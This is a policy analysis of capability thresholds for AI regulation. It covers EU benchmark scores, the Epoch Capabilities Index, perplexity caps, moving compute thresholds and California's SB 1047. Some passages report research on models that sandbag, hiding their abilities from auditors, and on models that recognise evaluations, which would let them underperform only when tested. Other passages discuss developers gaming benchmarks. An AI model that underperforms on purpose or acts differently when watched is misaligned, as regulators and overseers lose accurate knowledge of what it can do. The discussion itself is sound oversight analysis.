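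The screening steps make it easier for a developer to evade the threshold by lowering a benchmark result. If model A's developer lowered its MMLU-Pro result from 78% to 64%, the combined score would still be 1.37, well above the threshold. But nobody would calculate that score, because the first step would already have excluded the model.

The study contains an accidental example of weak elicitation. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored −2.66, far below even the small Llama 3.1 8B, because it repeatedly reached the output length limit before giving an answer. On the broader index that Epoch AI publishes, the same model is about 11 points ahead of GPT-4o. An unsuitable length limit was enough to move it from well above the line to near the bottom of the table. A developer could set such a limit deliberately and call it an oversight.

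Hobbhahn and colleagues have several replies to the concern that developers could manipulate their test results. The regulator would prescribe how to run each test, including the prompts and the number of runs, and would ban training on the test questions. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers might expose violations. If the regulator ran the same procedure and got a substantially better result, that result would count. A developer that deliberately scored low would also harm its reputation, because customers would take the score as a sign of a weak product.

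The argument from reputation is weaker than it looks because it assumes that buyers care about these particular scores. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that AI companies have stopped publishing results on MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro, presumably because the scores no longer improve. Newer comparisons use tasks closer to paid work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. A company with strong results on these tasks could do badly on HumanEval without losing customers, and might explain that it no longer optimises for such an old test. If developers report their scores only to the AI Office, customers won't see them. Reputation would be a better safeguard if the Commission published the scores and used benchmarks that companies still advertise.

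Letting the regulator's result take precedence helps correct for weak elicitation, since the regulator can supply better tools and a longer limit. It helps less with a model that has learned to underperform, because the model will do so for the regulator too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests that looked only at the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training consistently recovered the hidden abilities, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so it could lead to false accusations. This training requires access to the model's weights. The Commission can now demand the weights, so it could use this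 method in a disputed case.

If a model can recognise a test, its developer could also train it to do badly only when it sees one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, expects models to become still more aware of evaluation. Public benchmarks are probably the easiest to recognise, since their questions have been online for years. The European proposal favours public benchmarks because developers can then test their own models, though it would let the authority add hidden questions. The White House went further in 2026 and chose classified benchmarks.

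### How quickly the benchmarks and the reference age

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval was plausibly saturated and that MMLU-Pro soon would be. In their data, OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH-level-5. GPQA-diamond had the most room for improvement, with a best result of 72%, but in November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. As of December 2026, none of the four benchmarks reveals much about the differences between leading models.

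The study's rule may retire benchmarks too late. It treats a benchmark as saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. But many benchmarks contain faulty questions, so the real maximum is below 100%. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of MMLU questions have errors, and no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Read literally, the rule would never count such a test as saturated. The study would let the regulator lower the assumed maximum, but this solves the problem only if someone has checked the questions.

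The formula also has a maximum score of 4.90, which a model would get with perfect results on all four benchmarks. o3-mini already scored 3.11, about 2.1 points more than GPT-4o, so later models could gain at most 1.8 more. As their scores get closer together near the maximum, small errors determine which models match the reference.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids much of this. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, then uses these estimates to place all models on one scale. A model does not have to be tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI can add harder ones without starting again. According to Globaia, which charts the index, the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distances between models have meaning.

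The index shows how quickly GPT-4o would have become outdated as a reference. The scores up to Gemini 3 Pro come from one Epoch AI dataset. The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from a later article, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so the last gap could be off by a few points.

| Model | Release | ECI | Lead over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128 | – |
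| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 166 | 38 |

GPT-4o was 14 points behind the frontier within seven months of its release. By then Microsoft had released Phi-4, a much smaller open-weight model that scores about the same as GPT-4o, so a threshold at that level would have started to cover cheap products. The alternatives the researchers suggested for July 2025 also soon fell behind. Both o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 score about 142, and GPT-5 was eight points ahead of them two months before the study appeared. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate the frontier moves seven points between six-monthly reviews, nearly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.

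A regulator using such an index would face two new difficulties. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move older results by a few points. Unless the regulator fixed one edition of the index for each period, a model could cross a legal threshold even though neither the model nor the threshold had changed. The scores are also uncertain. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differ by two points, but their error ranges overlap, so it isn't certain which was ahead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that gives better-founded error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. A regulator could use it to estimate the probability that one model matches another, which would be fairer in close cases than comparing two point estimates.

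A single overall score also doesn't show differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra, with 166 overall, scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A model could therefore be below an overall threshold and still be the most capable in a dangerous field. The European formula has this weakness too, and Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that programming tests would be of little use for judging abilities in biology. This may be acceptable for the AI Act, because Article 3(64) refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models in general, but an overall score is a poor fit for a rule about one particular danger.

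### Comparing models with people

A rule could also compare models with people. Such a threshold would not move whenever a competitor released a better model, and it can lead to a very different assessment than a ranking of models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

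On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. AI developers would agree on the limits and have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI wants common rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and says it lost ground itself when it paused work on its most capable models in September.

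To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

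For example, if a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as for an even guess among four options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss". They measure it after pre-training, before they use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

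Pachocki had made the case for this measure on 22 November. He argues that most new abilities come from better prediction of text, and he published OpenAI's figures to start a common record. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of roughly 2 if he uses natural logarithms. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

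Perplexity has advantages over the benchmarks in the European study. It has not saturated, and a raw model predicting ordinary text has no sign that it is being tested. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. However, OpenAI measured perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

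Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it, which a complete set of rules would have to mitigate, and he emphasises that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports two problems that Anthropic sees in a limit on pre-training. Developers would be tempted to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the waiting time to develop better training methods.

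A measure that leaves out reinforcement learning misses much of the progress in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The ECI rose by 26 points over the same period, so a limit on perplexity would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examined 19 open-weight reasoning models and found that, at equal perplexity, ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open-weight models. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading closed-weight models, but if it held, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

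Gaming is also a serious concern. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it gives such text zero probability, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

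Even honestly reported perplexity figures are hard to compare, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 16, but if it is two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 each, the perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so comparing uncorrected figures would place them closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Ivanov applied a standard correction for this difference.

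A lower perplexity doesn't always mean more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. On ten yes-or-no questions, for example, one model might give the right answer a probability of 99% on nine and 0.1% on the tenth, for a perplexity of about 2.0. Another might get only eight right, giving the right answer a probability of 70% on each of those and 40% on each of the other two. Its perplexity would be about 1.6, which is better, because the measure heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

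Perplexity does not compare a model with people. A log-perplexity of 0.70 is a fixed number, and OpenAI would have to explain what it implies about human control. The proposal thus resembles the AI Act, which states its aim as a comparison but applies it using a fixed quantity.

Larsen and colleagues still support the idea with reservations. They think a third party could assemble a shared set of texts and that developers could improve the standard over time. They worry more that if developers keep finding better algorithms while the cap holds, models' abilities could jump as soon as someone lifts or breaks it, so they would limit research on those algorithms too. Their support also depends on a reasonable third party to judge compliance. Constantin notes that OpenAI's essay names no such party and does not specify the first limit or any penalty for crossing it. The education researcher Downes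 (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

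## Compute thresholds that move with the largest training run

Training compute is simpler to compare than benchmark scores or perplexity, because developers estimate it before training and nobody has to design a test. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning describe a "frontier-connected" compute threshold. Every three months, a regulator sets the threshold by dividing the training compute of the largest model so far by a fixed factor. Developers have extra duties, such as reporting, for any model they train in the next three months with more compute than that threshold.

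If the largest model took M FLOP and the margin is d orders of magnitude, the threshold is:

T = M / 10^d

The largest known training run on Epoch AI's summary page is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set one order of magnitude below this would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the fixed threshold in the EU AI Act. It could rise but never fall, because it depends on the largest training run to date, which stays the same even if the model is withdrawn from the market.

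Heim and Koessler mentioned the idea a year earlier, along with a stricter version that sets the threshold at the largest model, so that it covers only the very largest models. They would still let regulators override the formula as they learn which models are risky.

### How many models each threshold would cover

Kumar and Manning's main argument concerns the regulator's workload, which they forecast through 2028. They expect the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3, the growth rate from past training runs, and 3.4, the rate from a separate forecast of computing supply, with three times as much weight on the lower rate. They then assume that developers use 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to train models for release.

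The last step divides this training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of that year's training compute, and models in the next order of magnitude down used most of the rest. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues and that the largest model usually uses between 5% and 50% of the year's total. A program then draws models at random until each size group has used up its share. The table gives the median results of 1,000 runs.

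| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

These projections are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The number of models near the frontier could be from 6 to 35 in a given year.

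The table also exaggerates the advantage of the moving threshold, because the two fixed counts are cumulative and the moving count restarts every January. If we count only new models, the medians for 2028 imply about 48 above 10^25, 34 above 10^26 and 15 near the frontier. If the duties last as long as a model is in use, the moving threshold accumulates models too, and by the end of 2028 it would have covered roughly 60, compared with 81 for the fixed threshold at 10^26.

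The steady numbers in the last column follow mostly from the assumptions. Suppose the largest model takes 20% of a year's training compute, and the average model within a factor of ten of it is a third of its size. That average model takes about 6.7% of the total, so the group's 90% share is enough for 13 or 14 models, whether the total is 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP. The historical counts varied more, with 7, 19, 16 and 11 such models in 2020 through 2023. Kumar and Manning note that their intervals contain all four numbers, but the intervals are wide (5 to 34 for 2021), and they had used the same years to build their model.

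Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projects the size of the largest run from hardware spending, hardware prices and the length of training, then estimates how many other models will be close to that size. Its median projection is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. By the start of 2028, Epoch AI projects about 80, compared with their 47. By 2030 it projects 235, or between 61 and 528 in its more extreme scenarios.

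In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release 11 models in 2030 that are within a factor of ten of the largest. The number is 3 if investment stalls and only one or two developers can afford the biggest runs, and 56 if investment booms and spreads widely. Epoch AI chose these numbers as inputs, so they are not evidence that the count will be stable. But the scenarios suggest that a moving threshold keeps the workload small only if few companies can afford training runs close to the largest in size.

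The actual counts so far are old, but they are consistent with the forecasts. By June 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which is between Kumar and Manning's figures of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10^25. Among the models with numerical estimates, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26, and the estimate for Claude was speculative.

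Since then, 10^25 FLOP has become a modest amount of training compute. The largest data center in 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month, each using about twice the EU threshold (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Lee expects one Microsoft site to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

### An example with three laboratories

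Suppose laboratories A, B and C each train one model a year. A always finishes first, and the regulator updates the moving threshold before B and C start. In year one, A trains its model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which sets the threshold at 5 × 10^25. In year two, A uses ten times as much compute, and the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26. The table shows which models each threshold covers.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Fixed at 10^25 | Fixed at 10^26 | Moving |
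|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, year one | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, year one | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C, year one | 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, year two | 5 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, year two | 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C, year two | 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |

The 10^25 threshold covers every model, so it doesn't help the regulator decide where to focus. The 10^26 threshold does not apply to C in year one but applies in year two, once its model has grown. Under the moving threshold, C instead has extra duties in year one and loses them in year two, after building a model five times as large. That second model also took more compute than B's first, which was subject to the duties.

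C's second model is probably even stronger than these figures indicate, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Epoch AI cites estimates of this improvement ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. If C has access to the new algorithms, its 4 × 10^26 FLOP in year two are equivalent to between 7 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP in year one. Even the lower figure is more than A used for the largest model of year one. The moving threshold could therefore release C from its duties for a model more capable than any from a year earlier.

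The result also depends on the order in which the models are trained. If C had trained its second model before A finished, the threshold would still have been 5 × 10^25 and the duties would have applied to C. C can avoid them by waiting a few months for A to finish, which would not help it under a fixed threshold.

### When danger depends on being ahead

Whether the regulator should let C go depends on why it was worried about A's and B's first models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide a simple model of how abilities spread. A developer's investment i buys a number of operations, which depends on hardware prices, and those operations produce a level of performance, which depends on the algorithms:

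performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. As both improve over time, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, which is called the "access effect". For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys a better model, which is called the "performance effect". The biggest spenders therefore reach each new ability first. Smaller companies and eventually individuals follow, but by then the biggest spenders usually have a stronger model.

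A moving threshold makes sense if the danger comes from not knowing what a model can do. GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP, had abilities in mathematics and programming that nobody had seen before, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss some dangerous abilities until after release. By year two, researchers have had months to study A's and B's first models, so they should have a fair idea of what C's second model can do. A regulator with few staff would learn more from studying A's new model than from studying C's. For the same reason, Heim and Koessler consider models beyond the existing frontier the most important for a threshold to include.

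A moving threshold also makes sense if defenders can use the leading models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of security tools that find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. When C releases its second model, defenders may already have spent months using A's much stronger one.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 had the hacking abilities that the best closed-weight models had six or seven months earlier. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run takes about 17 months to rise to the size of today's record. Attackers could therefore have an open-weight model as capable as today's leader almost a year before the threshold stops applying to new runs of the leader's size.

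The argument for a moving threshold fails when a better model elsewhere does not reduce the danger. If B's first model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, C's second model probably can too, and the instructions work just as well after A releases a stronger model. The stronger model may not help defenders, either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker model. The argument also fails if models at some level of ability are inherently hard to control, since a more advanced model would not make them easier to control.

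For dangers like these, the access effect increases the risk every year because more people can afford to train such a model. The moving threshold stops applying to the model just as it becomes cheap to train. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to prepare, for instance by controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

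A gap in compute also matters less once a technology approaches its ceiling. Programs for recognising handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has made little practical difference. If some dangerous ability levelled off in the same way, C could match A in that ability with less than a tenth of the compute. The moving threshold would not apply to C, and defenders could no longer count on having a better model.

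A regulator could use both kinds of threshold for different duties. It could require developers above the moving threshold to search for unknown abilities and share what they find. It could also set a fixed threshold at the level where tests first found serious help with a weapon, and require developers above it to have safeguards against that use. C would then not have to run the exploratory tests in year two but would still need the safeguards.

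The fixed threshold would have to fall quickly to keep tracking the same ability. At the rates above, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take only 4 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. A threshold that low would bring back the large caseload that the moving threshold was supposed to prevent.

### Giant runs and secret figures

A moving threshold depends entirely on one training run. If A had used slightly more than 10^28 FLOP in year two, the threshold would have risen above B's 10^27 as well, and A would have been the only laboratory with extra duties. Such a run would cost about $7 billion at 2024 rental prices, so A is unlikely to do this just to exempt B. But the run could also exempt A's own mid-sized models, which makes the incentive more plausible for a company with many products.

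A giant training run doesn't have to produce a good model. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including programming and search. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

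Under this rule, one of the best models can fall below the threshold if it took much less compute to train than the largest model. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have put the moving threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. It estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, took 3.4 × 10^25. A developer that repeated Anthropic's run a few months later would have had no extra duties under the moving threshold, although the run would have been well above the EU's threshold.

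A threshold based on rank would be less sensitive to one run. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* classifies a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute at its release. Under a rule like that, A's run would take up only one of the ten places, however large it was. A could still push rivals out of the top ten by training several large models. The regulator would also need reliable figures for at least ten models to know where the cut-off is.

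Even one reliable compute figure can be hard to get. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders have to estimate, and Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which means they should be within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 of the true value, respectively.

Suppose the regulator knows A's compute in year two only to within a factor of three. The true figure is then between about 1.7 × 10^27 and 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, so the threshold is between 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27. At the low end it applies to both B and C, and at the high end to neither, even if both have reported their own compute exactly.

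Published compute figures for today's leading models already differ by a factor of two. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while EconoTimes gave 10^27 for leading models in December 2026. The moving threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the first figure and 10^26 on the second.

When a developer discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator that relied on such estimates would be judging models by ability again, and a developer could lower its apparent compute by making its model deliberately underperform on benchmarks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative faces a similar difficulty with a public question on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27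 FLOP before June 2027. It plans to use developers' statements if there are any, Epoch AI's estimates if there are not, and expert advice if it has neither. This approach is reasonable for a forecasting contest, but a company facing a fine would surely challenge it.

A legal duty to report compute would solve much of this for developers within the regulator's reach, but it would not help if the largest run took place in a country that refused to share the figure. Publishing the threshold would also reveal how much compute the leader used, because anyone could multiply the threshold by ten to find it. The regulator could round the threshold to the nearest half order of magnitude, which would hide the exact figure but make the margin less precise.

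### What training compute leaves out

Some weaknesses of training compute affect fixed and moving thresholds alike. According to Heim and Koessler, any compute threshold relies on three tendencies: more compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors mean greater abilities, and greater abilities mean greater risk. Each has exceptions, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

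Specialised models are one exception. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. Such tools fall far below a threshold set for general-purpose models, and the gap grows every year if the threshold moves with the largest run.

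New training methods can also suddenly weaken the link between compute and ability. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to refine models by training them to reason through problems. Epoch AI estimates that these methods achieve the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on refinement can spend $20 million and $2 million instead. If a threshold were set at a tenth of the largest run's compute, the first developer to use such a method could match the leader's performance while barely reaching the threshold.

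Distillation works in a similar way. If C trained its second model on answers from A's model, it might come close to A's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. This would raise C's total from 4 × 10^26 to 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than A's. But C could not calculate the total unless A disclosed its figure, and a small company that trained a modest model on a few thousand of A's answers would also have to add 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data but not the compute used to train the model that generates it, which is usually far greater.

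Neither kind of threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. A reasoning model can often solve harder problems given more time, so C could make up some of its disadvantage by using more compute on each answer. Developers are rapidly gaining the capacity to do this. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold. A company with many chips can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. A model can therefore be much more dangerous in the hands of a large company or a government than on one person's computer, even though its training compute is the same.

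Heim and Koessler consider a measure called "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms by estimating how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. It would catch C's second model under a fixed threshold, because C's effective compute would reflect the improvements since year one. It would not help much with a moving threshold, because A's effective compute would rise as well. Researchers have not agreed on which test of performance to use or when in training to apply it, and publishing the results could reveal a company's progress on algorithms. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to use effective compute yet, though they thought developers could use it internally to decide when a model needs new safety tests.

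## Comparison clauses in California, New York, Illinois and congressional bills

In May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047, which would have compared new models with those of 2024. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February, would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut their models down, and check whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The definition of a covered model changed several times, and a cost test had replaced the comparison by the time Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. A later California bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without any comparison, and New York and Illinois now use its threshold.

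### A comparison with the models of 2024

As introduced, SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance" on common benchmarks. It did not specify what the performance had to be similar to. The blogger thezvi, in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, took the comparison to be with the best current models, and thought at most three would qualify: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude. But the comparison could also be with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. On that reading, GPT-4 would probably not have been covered, since outside estimates put its training compute at about a fifth of that amount.

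The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The date tied the comparison to 2024 models, so the standard would not rise with the frontier. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, the clause was a response to concerns that more efficient training would soon make 10^26 too high. A footnote adds that the words "in 2024" had also been left in the plain compute test by mistake. Read literally, they would have limited that test to models trained in 2024.

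The clause amounted to a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same performance, the threshold after n years is:

T = 10^26 / g^n

Epoch AI's range for g, 1.8 to 5.3, would put the 2028 threshold between about 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. At 2024 rental prices, the computing for a training run of that size would cost between $90,000 and $7 million. The range is so wide that a developer with a mid-sized model could not have known whether the law covered it.

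Developers also had no publicly known model to compare against, because none had passed 10^26 operations when the Senate voted. The first, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025. A developer would have had to estimate how well a hypothetical model would have performed, presumably by extrapolating from smaller ones.

Distilled models might have fallen outside the clause altogether. The clause was based on the performance one could expect from the *quantity* of compute, and much of a distilled model's performance comes from the model that produced its training data. The distilled model's developer could have argued that nobody would expect such good results from so little compute.

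### Objections to the comparison

In a letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, an industry coalition complained that there was "little to no certainty as to what this translates to in practice" and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. The prediction is a fair criticism of the 10^26 figure, but the comparison was meant to cover equally capable models that used less compute. The coalition's objection that small models can be more dangerous than large ones applies to both the figure and the comparison.

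The California Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would determine which benchmarks were "commonly used". The February version had referred to industry best practices and standard-setting organisations, but the April version named no one. Wiener promised to clarify which models the bill would cover in the future.

Dean Ball, a critic of the bill whom thezvi quotes, objected that it would apply to any model that reached the same performance, whatever its budget, and therefore to startups. thezvi replied that no open-weight model came close to the leading ones and that only companies such as Mistral and Meta might soon have to worry. Both could be right, because they read the reference differently. Few startups will ever match a reference that moves with the best models, but a growing number of companies will be able to match one that stays at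 the 2024 level. Ball's objection was the stronger one because the legislature chose the fixed reference.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a related concern that the bill would eventually cover smaller models with similar general capability, even if they did worse on every individual benchmark. This concern probably comes from a clause in the February version covering any model that fell short on a specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". The clause made it harder to escape the law by failing one test, but it also left developers without a score that would reliably exempt them.

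The bill used another comparison to exempt models from most of its duties. Under the April version, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if it expected the new model to score lower than a suitable reference model on all relevant benchmarks and to have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model outside the definition that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had an exemption. Because each new model had to score lower than its reference, successive exemptions could not extend to more and more capable models, at least if the scores were accurate.

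That was a big assumption because, as thezvi points out, a developer could sandbag or benefit from another company's gaming of the benchmarks. If an earlier company had inflated its scores by training for the benchmarks, the next one could score lower by not doing so, even with a more capable model.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes a more basic objection from the California Chamber of Commerce. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could not test it until afterward. The committee called this confusing and removed the exemption in June. It also saw little sense in treating models above a certain size as inherently risky and then fully exempting some of them.

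### A cost test and an agency

On 5 June 2024 the California Legislature published an amended text that deleted the comparison with models of 2024. A covered model now had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, at average market prices for cloud services. Wiener said "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

Supporters of a strict bill saw this as a serious loss. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* calls the switch "The Big Flip" because an alternative way to meet the definition had become an additional requirement. *Legal Considerations* describes how the same change affects the definition over time. The comparison would have kept the bill from missing capable models trained with less compute, while the cost test kept it from covering models that had become cheap to train.

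The effect of the cost test also depends on the price of computing. When that price halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so the effective threshold doubles. *Legal Considerations* assumes that a run above 10^26 FLOP cost more than $100 million in 2024. If so, the cost test made no difference at first. But Heim and Koessler estimated a cost of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, and at that price a model would already have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to qualify. At half that price, it would need about 2.9 × 10^26.

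NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objects that there is no meaningful average price, because cloud contracts typically include individual prices, incentives and discounts. The bill let the developer make a reasonable assessment of the average, so a company just above the $100 million threshold could have looked for a defensible way to calculate a lower one.

The Assembly committee added a power to update the compute threshold annually from 2027. Like Heim and Koessler, it thought the threshold might have to rise or fall, and it wanted to avoid overwhelming the regulator.

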